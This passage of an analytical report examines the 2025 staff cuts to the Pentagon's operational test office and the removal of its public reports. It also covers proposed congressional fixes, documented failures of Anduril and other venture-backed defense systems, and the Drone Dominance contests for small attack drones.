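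Testers can reduce the burden by repeating fewer trials and concentrating on what the update probably affected. To do that, they need to know what the supplier changed, which is another reason for the Pentagon to obtain technical data in the original contract. Some updates repair dangerous faults, so refusing them isn't a safe alternative.

Changing suppliers, like a very large update, makes earlier test results much less useful. After Palantir replaced Claude in the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon could learn little about the new models from earlier tests of Claude. Being able to change models within months gives the Pentagon bargaining power, but each time it has to pay for new tests or accept a product it knows less about.

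The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, has a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoD (2024), which took effect on December 9, 2024. DoD's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), a guide to developmental testing, followed in September 2025. DOT&E said in March 2026 that it would overhaul its policies and manuals, but it does not appear to have released a 2026 revision of the AI manual. After the cuts, the office had far fewer people to apply the guidance than when it wrote the manual.

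### The cuts of May 2025

In a memo of May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the operational test office to stop any work that was redundant or that the law didn't require, and to cut its civilian staff to 30. The memo also ended the office's contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times (2026). Congress's auditors examined the results in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), which they published on June 30, 2026. Their figures for authorized civilian posts show where the cuts fell:

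| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber group had almost recovered by January 2026, while the land warfare group had regained only one of the 15 posts it had lost.

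Other sources give a higher starting figure. Military Times reports 126 authorized civilian posts before the cuts, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that 106 of them were filled. Both figures come from the same GAO audit, whose table may leave out units that the reorganization abolished. The sources agree that the order left 30 civilian posts.

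The staff who assess individual programs, called action officers, told GAO that they had to take on more programs, some in fields they didn't know. They said expertise was particularly lacking in electronic warfare, which includes jamming radio signals and is a serious threat to drones. The office also lost its senior civilian deputy directors, who had ranked roughly with two-star generals. Rank matters because the office often has to tell a weapon program's military leaders that their test is inadequate.

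The Institute for Defense Analyses, the nonprofit research center that had advised on Future Combat Systems, managed the Pentagon's test data. When contractor support ended suddenly and the institute stopped work, action officers also lost access to the data for about two months. The Pentagon had come to depend on one outside organization for its own test records, much as it depends on manufacturers for repair data. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own data repository.

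GAO reported that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity and raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls." It did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office had missed. This is only slightly reassuring after one year, because major weapons take many years to develop and a fault that nobody has documented won't appear in an audit.

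### A shorter oversight list

The office's oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in fiscal year 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some of this decline was harmless, because programs had completed their testing, been canceled by the Pentagon, or had their entries merged with others. In other cases, the office removed programs because it decided that its oversight was no longer necessary.

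POGO gives different numbers, 251 before the cuts and 152 after. The office issues its lists at irregular intervals, so POGO and GAO probably counted on different dates. The difference may also reflect the office's 2025 review, which combined some programs and kept others on the list only for live-fire tests of survivability and lethality. A count of the programs under operational test oversight would therefore be lower than a count of the whole list.

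Although the list of programs was shorter, the number of programs per civilian post rose from about three before the cuts to almost four in early 2026, even after the office had regained some staff, according to GAO's figures.

The largest gap was in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route that many prototypes now use. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more middle-tier efforts. But in February 2026 the office's list included only 15 of the roughly 110 efforts, and action officers feared that the services could use the route to avoid required tests. A service can still test a weapon that isn't on the list, but nobody outside the service has to approve the test plan or send Congress an independent report on the results.

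The test office continued to report poor results after it was cut. Of the systems it could judge in fiscal year 2025, it found four of 11 (36 percent) effective and three of 13 (23 percent) suitable, compared with 53 and 48 percent over the previous nine years. The 2025 numbers are too small to establish a trend, but the office was not approving systems automatically. However, it lacked enough data for a full assessment in ten of its 28 system evaluations. That year's record is also weak evidence of the cuts' long-term effect, because the fiscal year ended only four months after Hegseth's memo.

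### The case for a smaller office

Hegseth said that an internal review had found redundant and nonessential work, and that the cuts would save $300 million a year and get weapons to troops faster. In November 2025 he applied the same reasoning to the whole buying system, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Troops may be safer if they get an imperfect drone this year than if they wait for a better one that arrives after the war.

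A former senior defense official defended the cuts more specifically in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*. The services conduct the tests and write the first evaluations, and the test office adds a separate assessment. Because the services do so much testing, the official thought a smaller office was unlikely to make equipment less safe. The official said a change in testing standards would be more worrying, but the order didn't appear to include one.

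In November 2025 Hegseth told the Pentagon to reduce test oversight and streamline testing requirements. The test office now plans to use more of contractors' test data and to reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. A sensible reason is that ignoring good data is wasteful when a program may need hundreds of trials. But a supplier can choose easy conditions or stop a series of trials when the results favor its product. Its data are much more useful if government testers helped plan the trials and can also see the failures.

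The services' own testing may also be shrinking. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, Democrats on the armed services committees, referred to cuts in the services' test capabilities in a letter to Hegseth released in August (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026). And Congress created the test office in 1983 because the services controlled their own tests.

The Pentagon has not explained how the cuts would save $300 million a year. Cutting 96 posts would save about $24 million a year if each cost $250,000, so most of the savings would have to come from elsewhere, such as contractor support. If weaker oversight led to one more failure as expensive as the IVAS headset, the loss would equal six years of savings. But that failure happened while the office was fully staffed, so independent testing doesn't always prevent such mistakes.

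The Pentagon's stronger argument is that testing often comes too late to help. A separate GAO audit, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), compared the Pentagon's policies with the methods of leading companies. Those companies involve testers from the start, repeatedly test early versions with users, and use digital twins, virtual copies of a product that engineers can test and change. The Pentagon's policies for major and middle-tier programs, which account for most of its spending on weapons, largely left these methods out.

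GAO described testing as a warning system because a late test often reveals that the original plan was unrealistic. It made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 the Pentagon had not addressed any of them, according to the letter from Warren and Norcross.

Earlier testing could be both faster and safer, but it's hard to see how a much smaller staff could do more of it. Testers who join a program at the start have to follow it for years. They also need access to the contractor's digital twin, which the government may not get unless the contract provides for that access.

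### Whether suppliers played a part

The cuts were a political choice. Hegseth ordered them, and the Pentagon later acknowledged to Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, had been involved in the internal review. By 2025 the defense market had been concentrated for more than 25 years, so concentration can't explain the timing of the cuts. Decisions by Congress and the Pentagon also caused the loss of government testers in the 1990s.

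Suppliers may have had influence, but there is no public evidence that they asked for the cuts. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth whether the services or defense industry representatives had helped decide which programs left the oversight list. They requested an answer by August 26, 2026, and none appears to be public. Their question is worth asking because companies had a motive to seek the cuts, especially start-ups that needed a production contract quickly. But the services had also long complained about the office.

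Market structure has more to do with how much harm the cuts could cause, because the Pentagon needs independent testing most in the markets where it has the fewest suppliers. If several companies sell similar drones, military units can compare them, and each company has a reason to point out its rivals' faults. But if one company supplies the command software, the government's testers may be the only outsiders who know how often it fails.

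### The withdrawn reports

On July 30, 2026, a month after GAO published its audit, the test office removed the links on its website to 25 years of annual reports, which summarize how major weapons performed in tests. POGO found that many of the files were still online in mid-August for anyone who knew the addresses, and it published an archive of them. The link to the current list of programs the office oversees now works only for people with a Pentagon access card. Some contractors' employees have one, so they can see the list while the public can't.

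The Pentagon called the removal "a proactive measure" to strengthen operational security. Test reports can reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, but the law already lets the office put sensitive findings in a classified report as long as it also gives Congress an unclassified version. Another statute requires the Pentagon to post such reports to Congress on a public website. POGO concluded that the removal appears to violate federal law. The removal probably also did little for security, since foreign governments had years to download the files.

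Warren and Norcross demanded that Hegseth restore the public weapons testing reports (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Investors and other customers had few other places to find out that a product had performed badly. Without the reports, concern for their reputation gives companies less reason to test carefully.

### What Congress proposed

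Congress had already tried to protect the office through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. The Pentagon's next budget request proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Congress also asked for a report on how the reorganization had affected testing. The office missed the deadline and had still not delivered it in May 2026.

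In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further and approved a legal framework for autonomous weapons in its defense bill for fiscal year 2027. The framework would write the directive's senior review into law, so a defense secretary could no longer abolish it with a memo. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

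The framework would make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The office would take on this large and difficult job just as the Pentagon was proposing to cut most of its budget.

The committee also proposed a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which could make up for some of the limits of testing. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses will probably not appear in a 230-trial test, but it should appear several times if troops use the weapon thousands of times. Shared records would let testers recognize the pattern even if each unit saw the fault only once. The repository would work only if units reported honestly and it covered updates, so that testers could tell which version had failed.

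The December 8, 2026 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes some smaller testing provisions. Section 212 covers the test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. The House committee's June version, as reproduced by the legislative tracking site Bill Sponsor, would require the office to have enough deputy directors and to appoint them all from the senior civilian ranks. It doesn't mention the annual reports, so lawmakers seem to have added that subject after the office took down the links.

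Section 217 also creates a repository, which in the House committee's version is a directory of places to test weapons, including government ranges, universities and private companies. It would not collect reports of failures. Contractors that the Pentagon approves could use the directory, which could help a start-up that has no test range of its own.

Section 218, which has the same title as a section of U.S. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), changes the rules for an alternative testing route for certain programs. This route could bring in the early, repeated tests that GAO recommends or let programs do less testing, depending on who decides which programs may use it and what evidence those programs must produce.

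The part of the December bill that covers research and testing contains neither the autonomy framework nor the incident repository. This doesn't show that negotiators dropped them, because the Senate committee had not put them in that part of its own bill either. The research and testing part of the December bill would also bar trainee pilots from flying the Air Force's new T-7 training jet until the service has completed tests and corrected problems. Congress can evidently still require tests before a particular aircraft is used, even when the Pentagon wants less oversight in general.

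## What trials of venture-backed systems have shown, 2018 to 2026

Most known failures of venture-backed companies' systems became public through leaked documents, videos and interviews. These cases are a poor guide to how often the systems fail, because nobody outside the companies and the government knows how many trials went well. They are more useful as evidence of who noticed each fault and how the buyer responded.

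### The Navy's drone boats

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Anduril's Lattice software. More than a dozen didn't follow their instructions and automatically went idle, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Navy personnel towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m.

The stopped boats became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, although stopping after a software error is safer than continuing. In a routine follow-up report, four sailors complained of continuous safety and security violations and wrote that Anduril had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and vetted the software configuration immediately. The Wall Street Journal saw the report and described it that November in an article quoted in the blog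 post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

A more dangerous accident followed in June, involving software from L3Harris, an established contractor. Katrina Manson describes it in her book *Project Maven*, in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). The Navy was testing small boats that ran on either L3Harris's or Anduril's software, and support vessels were towing them out to sea with the software switched off. An operator on the dock accidentally sent one boat a message that disabled its safety lock. The L3Harris software then started and tried to keep the boat 80 meters from every other object, including the vessel towing it. The boat sped back and forth on its towline until the towing vessel capsized and threw its captain into the water. Other crews rescued the captain, who was not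 seriously hurt.

A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the Navy halted the activity for a safety stand-down, a pause for everyone involved to review procedures. The stand-down was therefore a response to this accident, not to the Lattice failure in May. Engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their operating mode prominently. L3Harris said the operator wasn't its employee. Even so, it is poor design to let one mistaken message start a boat tied to a crewed vessel, and the new button suggests the fix was simple.

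In July a third test went wrong. One drone boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another hit it and vaulted over its deck, according to Jeans of Reuters. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats. The Maritime Executive thought the stalled boat was Saronic's and the other was BlackSea's. A BlackSea boat had also been in the June accident.

The three failures had different causes and involved several companies, so they don't show that one supplier was unusually careless. Haste may have contributed. The June test was part of Replicator, a Pentagon program that was supposed to deliver thousands of air and sea drones by August 2025 but delivered hundreds. Manson reports that the rival companies would start sharing safety lessons after the June accident. This is encouraging because a company usually has little reason to help a competitor avoid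 the same mistakes.

### Crashes in Air Force and Army tests

In November 2025 an Air Force plane released an Altius, a winged Anduril drone that can conduct surveillance or carry munitions, over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiraled to earth in a separate test shortly afterward. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reported both crashes from an Air Force test summary that the news agency had obtained. On the day of the Air Force demonstration, the Pentagon announced that it would buy more Altius drones for up to $50 million, under a contract for testing, training and support. Officials had presumably approved the purchase before they knew the result.

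A video from a military exercise in Hohenfels, Germany, in January 2025 shows another Anduril drone, the helicopter-like Ghost X, spinning out of control and crashing near troops. Anduril blamed a rotor and said it had fixed the problem. A spokesperson for the Army's 10th Mountain Division said the Ghost X had performed strongly in several climates but needed better power management in extreme cold.

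Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* quotes much of the company's long reply to its critics. "We do fail … a lot," Anduril wrote. It said that more than 200 engineers at six sites run thousands of tests a year, and that reporters had picked out a handful of failures without context. In one Altius trial, for example, a software fault made the launch tube recoil in a way that raised safety concerns. Anduril paused the demonstration, fixed the fault and flew the drone successfully two days later. It also said it had corrected the drone boats' software before their testing resumed.

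The company is right that tests should expose failures. Many Pentagon programs suffered after they gave up the cycle of testing, fixing and retesting, and a company that never sees a failure is probably testing too gently.

The argument is less convincing for a product that troops already use. Anduril had described the Altius as ready for battle and sent about 100 to Ukraine in 2023, two years before the crashes at Eglin. The crashes would be less worrying if testers were trying a new version or a more difficult launch, but the public doesn't know whether they were.

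### Anduril's drones in Ukraine

Anduril also sent about 40 of its original Ghost drones to Ukraine early in the war that began in 2022. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Russian jamming disrupted the drones and frustrated the soldiers who used them. One source said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could throw a drone off its planned route.

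An Anduril spokesperson replied that everyone had trouble with jamming at first. The company says jamming left many drones with hit rates of 10 to 15 percent, and that it kept engineers in Ukraine at its own expense to monitor and update its drones. It delivered the redesigned Ghost X to the front in December 2023 and says this model later met new standards in Ukraine and in U.S. government tests of electronic warfare.

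If that account is accurate, soldiers' feedback led to a better drone within about two years, but the soldiers had to do the testing while fighting a war. A trial with strong jamming might have revealed the weakness before anyone depended on the drone.

The evidence on how well the drones work now is mixed. Britain's defense ministry said the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with the Altius drones it received under a £30 million contract announced in March 2025. Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment, citing secrecy laws. A Ukrainian deputy prime minister said 96 percent of the one million drones sent to the front in 2024 were made in Ukraine. By that count, Western companies supplied few of the drones, but this may reflect price and supply as much as quality.

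### Telling useful failures from poor quality control

Crashes alone can't show whether a company is testing thoroughly or building carelessly, because both produce crashes. Knowing how many trials it ran would help. Anduril says the Altius has flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments, but it did not give the results of those hours, and Reuters could not find out how many test flights had failed. A failure rate therefore can't be calculated from the hours.

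Evidence that repairs work would also help. A single successful flight two days after a failure is weak evidence that a repair worked, unless the fault used to occur on every flight. A drone that crashes on one flight in ten has a 90 percent chance of completing its next flight even if nobody has fixed anything. Testers would need 22 successful flights in a row to be reasonably confident that the drone is at least 90 percent reliable.

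Anduril says one Army brigade flew its Ghost X drone nearly 400 times and was "300 percent more effective" against its opponents than units without the drone.

The comparison is with units that had no Ghost X, so it doesn't show whether a rival's drone would have done as well. Anduril also didn't say how many of the 400 flights failed.

The kind of fault also matters, because engineers can learn about a design when a drone crashes as they push it beyond its earlier limits, while a loose object in an engine more likely points to careless preparation. In August 2025, an uncrewed fighter jet developed by Anduril suffered engine damage before a planned test flight. *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure*, a defense of the company in The Daily Wire, attributes the damage to a nail. Wired's *Anduril Wants to Own the Future of War Tech* describes a young engineer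 who burned a hand assembling an igniter at the company's rocket motor factory, and whose previous job was at a maker of outdoor gear.

Neither incident proves that Anduril's quality control is weak, since accidents happen at established factories too. Inspection records, the share of units that inspectors reject and the number of faults that recur after repair would be much better evidence. The Pentagon could require suppliers to provide this data, along with a log of every trial and the software version used.

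### The Army's new command system

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control system, or NGC2, is meant to give commanders and soldiers a shared, current picture of the battlefield. In July 2025 the Army gave Anduril a $100 million contract to build a prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. Lockheed Martin developed a parallel version with a different Army division. By August 2026 NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, for tasks such as planning, radio communication and flying drones, all connected by Anduril's Lattice software.

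Anduril had a prototype working in a field test eight weeks after winning the contract. But on September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorizing the prototype, severely criticized its security in a memo quoted in Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025): "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing."

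The memo described two main weaknesses. First, any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. A spy, or a hacker with one stolen account, could have read classified information without any record of it. Second, the system ran applications from other companies that the Army had not checked. One contained 25 serious flaws, and three others each had over 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk," and saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight," according to Pomerleau in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

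The memo became public about four weeks later, when Breaking Defense obtained it. Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot," and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the process had let the Army quickly identify and mitigate the weaknesses (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*).

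In Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025), Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, explained that the company had turned on features that Lattice already had but that the first prototype had left out. If so, the repair was easy, and Anduril had known how to make the system safer before the Army complained. But it also means that the prototype went into a field test without basic protections, whose absence spectators at a demonstration would not notice. That fits the prediction that companies under pressure to win contracts will prioritize visible performance, although the Army had asked for a prototype quickly and shares the responsibility.

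Investors learned of the test results in the memo only because it leaked. Reuters reported that Palantir's shares closed 7.5 percent lower on the Friday after the memo came out. Other news may have contributed, but the fall suggests that investors react to bad test results when they hear about them.

### From prototype to contract

The Army kept testing. The developers planned to work for three weeks, put the result in the field, collect feedback and start on the next version. This is a good way to find faults early, but each new version makes the evidence from the last one less useful. In December 2025 Congress was considering a defense bill that would withhold half of the program's development money until the Army reported on it, according to The Washington Times (2025).

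In a May 2026 exercise in Colorado, the system connected more than 2,500 devices under simulated cyber and electronic attack (Ceder, 2026, *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system*). The next month, the Army chose Anduril over Lockheed Martin to lead work on the common data layer, the software that lets all the applications use the same information. Lockheed Martin's new role was to help deploy Anduril's product.

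About 10,000 soldiers used NGC2 during a ten-day exercise in the Mojave Desert in late July. They liked the live tracking of friendly forces and some of the AI applications. But hardware overheated, connections failed fairly often and some applications didn't show all the data soldiers needed, according to DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026). Soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in ice water. Some kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets.

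The exercise also produced some evidence that the security repairs were real. An officer said in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) that monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it. A year earlier, the Army had been unable to see what users were doing. Officials also said every application now goes through code scans and technical reviews, and that Army Cyber Command had assessed the system's defenses during the past year. These are the Army's own statements, and no second memo has become public that would let outsiders check whether all the original weaknesses are gone.

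Army leaders said the system was ready to expand. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), published three weeks after the exercise, called for better information on schedule and cost to support that expansion. On September 30 Anduril won a five-year Army contract with a ceiling of $1.8 billion. About 9 percent of that, $162.8 million, is for an initial period to extend the data layer to I Corps, the headquarters for Army forces in the Pacific. The rest depends on options that the Army can decline.

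The contract therefore gives the Army a way out if the next trials go badly. General Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, said in July that the Army would walk away from technology that didn't perform as advertised. That threat is credible to the maker of a radio or a single application, which the Army can replace. It is less credible to the supplier of the data layer now that Lockheed Martin is no longer a rival, and it will weaken as more units switch to NGC2. Another corps had begun replacing its older network with NGC2 by September, according to *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026).

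Anduril says that no single company should control every part of the system and that a common data layer makes it easier to add other companies' products. Both points are reasonable, but neither makes it easier to replace the data layer itself.

### The border towers

Anduril's surveillance towers on the Mexican border have been in daily use for years. They use AI to tell people from vehicles and animals, and they alert Border Patrol agents. The Pentagon's test office has no role because the buyer is U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security.

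*The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026), an investigation for MIT Technology Review, opens with the case of José Morales Bernal, who crossed into New Mexico on April 8, 2024, within range of three surveillance towers. Landfill workers spotted Morales before the Border Patrol did, and Morales was later found dead of exposure 360 feet from the nearest tower.

Reporters compared nearly 4,000 places where human remains were found with the locations of nearly 600 surveillance towers from several makers. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the investigation, reports that they counted more than 1,050 deaths within the towers' advertised range between 2015 and early 2026, most of them outside blind spots. More than 110 of the deaths were within range of towers Anduril had built since 2021. The total is probably too low because US Customs and Border Protection doesn't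 publish a full map of its towers, and Texas has no statewide online record of such deaths. The reporters requested files from sheriffs in 17 Texas counties and got usable records from 14.

A death near a tower doesn't prove that the tower failed. A rescue requires the camera to capture the person, the software to identify them as human, and an agent to receive the alert and act on it. Current and former agents and officials described failures at each stage. Some said that algorithms had mistaken groups of people for cattle, and others that agents were too stretched to respond. Anduril replied that CBP operates the towers after delivery and that a nearby incident doesn't mean a tower missed anything.

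The numbers also do not show that Anduril's towers are better or worse than others. Anduril's account for about a tenth of the deaths, but they have been standing for only part of the period. A fair comparison would need counts of the people who passed each tower, the people it detected, and the people whom agents rescued as a result.

CBP could answer much of this by checking its records of alerts and images against each death. Sources told the reporters that CBP has never done such an audit, although it has been able to since at least 2015. CBP says it evaluates the technology on detection, response coordination, agent safety and mission outcomes.

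CBP has meanwhile become more dependent on Anduril. In July 2025 it confirmed to The Intercept (2025) that Anduril was the only approved supplier of border towers under a new law. That December it ordered more than 200 longer-range towers for $363 million, according to Defense Daily's *CBP Awards Anduril $363 Million For Extended Range Surveillance Towers*, and it plans to add nearly 1,500 towers by 2034. Even with only one supplier, an audit would be useful, because CBP could ask for better software or send more agents to the places where people die. But CBP would have more influence over Anduril if it could buy the next towers from another company.

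### Who found the faults

| Case | Who noticed the problem | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Drone boats with Lattice, May 2025 | Sailors in a Navy test | A newspaper saw their report |
| Altius crashes, November 2025 | Air Force testers | Reuters reported on a test summary |
| Ghost X crash, January 2025 | Soldiers in an exercise | Someone posted a video online |
| Ghost drones in Ukraine | Soldiers in combat | Sources spoke to reporters |
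| NGC2 security, September 2025 | An Army technology official | Breaking Defense obtained a memo |
| NGC2 hardware, July 2026 | Soldiers in an exercise | The Army invited reporters to watch |
| Border towers, 2015 to 2026 | Border agents and reporters | Reporters matched deaths to towers |

Government testers and officials found the faults in the boats, the Altius and the first version of NGC2, so official testing worked to some extent. The border towers are the most worrying case, because reporters had to assemble evidence that the buyer already had. In the Ukrainian case, users discovered the weakness while already relying on the product.

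These cases do not show that venture-backed companies build worse systems than the older contractors. The Sergeant York gun failed its tests badly, L3Harris's software was involved in the most dangerous of the boat accidents, and the operational test office found that fewer than half of the systems it could judge in fiscal year 2025 were effective. Reporters also have more reason to write about a famous start-up's crashed drone than about a faulty radio from a company few readers know. But a company that tests privately can keep its failures secret, so the known cases could understate the problem as easily as exaggerate it.

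No public source counts failures per flight or per hour for similar products at a similar stage of development, which a fair comparison would require. The closest thing to a direct contest was NGC2, in which the Army tried Anduril's and Lockheed Martin's versions for nearly a year. The Army announced that Anduril had won, but it doesn't appear to have published either system's scores.

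## Competitions that keep suppliers replaceable, 2023 to 2026

The Army's contest between two versions of NGC2 was small, and outsiders could barely follow it. In 2026 the Pentagon ran larger and more open contests for small attack drones. It publicly ranked the leading companies and divided its orders among them. The Air Force ordered uncrewed jets from two companies and began a separate competition for the software that will control them. Both programs rely heavily on newer companies and are the best evidence so far that new entrants can improve testing.

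### What a rival adds to a test

A drone that hits 80 targets in 100 attempts could be excellent or mediocre, depending on the wind, the jamming and the operator's skill. If a rival drone hits 95 under the same conditions, the buyer learns that a better result was possible. Testers lost this kind of evidence in the 1990s wherever mergers left only one design. It is also harder for a company to blame the weather for a poor result when other drones performed well in it.

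The buyer can also switch suppliers after a bad result, as in the earlier example of a defective weapon. This only works if enough companies take part, and most of the companies competing to supply cheap drones are young. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* reports that neither Lockheed Martin nor Anduril entered the first drone contest, and that the largest defense companies had struggled for years to match the low prices of the drones used in Ukraine.

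### The drone contests

The Pentagon started its Drone Dominance Program in December 2025. It plans to spend about $1.1 billion on more than 200,000 cheap drones, mainly the "one-way" kind that destroy themselves when they attack. The War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* describes a series of four main contests, called Gauntlets. The Defense Innovation Unit runs them jointly with the Test Resource Management Center, which looks after the Pentagon's test ranges. Two had taken place by September 2026:

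| | Gauntlet I | Gauntlet II |
|---|---|---|
| Place and date | Georgia, February to March | Michigan, June (qualifier); Colorado, August (final) |
| Entrants | About 25 companies | 49 companies in the qualifier, 19 in the final |
| Who flew the drones | Troops, except in optional trials with warheads | Company pilots in the qualifier, troops in the final |
| Companies that won orders | 11 | 9 |
| Drones the Pentagon planned to buy | 30,000 | About 60,000 |

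In the first contest, troops had two hours of training before they attacked fixed targets, some in open country up to about 10 kilometers away and others in a built-up area within about two kilometers. Each company received a score out of 100 that combined the two missions, the troops' opinions and an estimate of how many drones it could make. Skycutter, a British company, came first with 99.3 points and received an order for up to 2,500 drones. The company in tenth place scored 70.1 and received an order for 1,600. Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* reports that the answers to the question "Would you take this drone to battle?" matched all the other results.

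The organizers designed the second contest so that a company couldn't win with a few carefully built samples. Under the plan in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*, each company brought about 20 drones to the qualifier at its own expense and used its own pilots, whose skill can hide how hard a drone is to fly. Companies that qualified then had to deliver 120 drones under a fixed-price order at least two weeks before the final, or face disqualification. Troops with four days of training would fly the drones in the final.

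The drones flew much farther in the second contest. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that only 24 percent reached 10 kilometers in the first contest, while all 11 designs in the long-distance part of the second reached 15 kilometers. Some of the gain probably came from the qualifier, which had already eliminated the weakest designs.

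The winners also changed. Swarm Defense Technologies, XTEND Reality and Vector earned places in September after winning no orders in March. Auterion, Griffon Aerospace, Ascent AeroSystems and Ukrainian Defense Drones won orders in March but did not place in September, even though Griffon and Ukrainian Defense Drones were two of only three companies that had delivered their entire first order by late August. A supplier could therefore deliver everything the Pentagon had ordered and still lose its place to a company with a better drone, which is very different from the position of the F-35's maker.

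The 23 designs in the final flew 1,858 sorties, or about 81 each, which is enough to separate drones with very different hit rates. If one drone hits its target 80 percent of the time and another 60 percent, the better drone will be ahead after 81 attempts each more than 99 percent of the time. But if the true rates are 81 and 80 percent, the ranking is little better than chance. In the first contest, six of the 11 winners scored between 70 and 73, so luck may well have decided their order. The company in sixth place still received an order for 400 more drones than the company in tenth.

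Officials acknowledged some of these limits when they called the first ranking a "snapshot" of how the invited companies performed in particular missions, not a list of the best drones in America, according to DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026).

A good score also doesn't show that a company can build thousands of identical drones. The Pentagon wanted the winners of the first contest to deliver everything within four and a half months. Roblin (2026) reported in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that more than five months later, the Pentagon's public tracker listed 13,440 of the 22,320 drones ordered as delivered. He thinks the likely cause is an industry-wide shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts that comply with the ban on Chinese components. For three companies, every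 drone delivered was still awaiting inspection, which could mean faults or just slow paperwork.

The shortage also suggests that the suppliers are less independent of one another than the ranking implies. If several drone makers buy the same motor because few others are legal, a fault in that motor could ground all their drones at once, and switching from one of these makers to another of them wouldn't help.

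### Combat experience from Ukraine

Drones face harsher conditions in the war in Ukraine than on any American test range. Neros, the California start-up that came second in the first contest, sent prototypes there in September 2023 and has revised its Archer drone in response to reports from the front. Renegade, a Danish start-up, also tests its prototypes in Ukraine and can change a design within days of hearing from operators.

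Skycutter developed its winning drone with SkyFall, a Ukrainian company that makes 123,000 drones a month, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). The two companies redesigned the drone to remove Chinese parts. It can trail a fiber-optic cable, which carries the operator's commands and can't be jammed by radio.

Combat experience didn't guarantee success in the American contests. Ukrainian Defense Drones and Renegade both failed to win places in the second contest. It may have rewarded qualities that matter less at the front, or other companies may have caught up.

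Evidence from combat is also incomplete and hard to interpret. When an operator loses contact with a one-way drone, there may be no way to tell whether jamming, enemy fire or a bad solder joint brought it down, and investigators can rarely inspect the drone. Units have more reason to report a destroyed tank than a drone that hit the wrong vehicle. A contest on a range can record every attempt under known conditions, so combat and range evidence are most useful together.

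The pace of the war limits how long either kind stays valid. Lieutenant Colonel Leo Burkardt, who is responsible for the contests' test design, said that about every 45 days, battlefield feedback changes what a drone needs to do. With a contest every six months, those needs could change about four times before a new ranking replaces the old one.

### Buying an aircraft and its software separately

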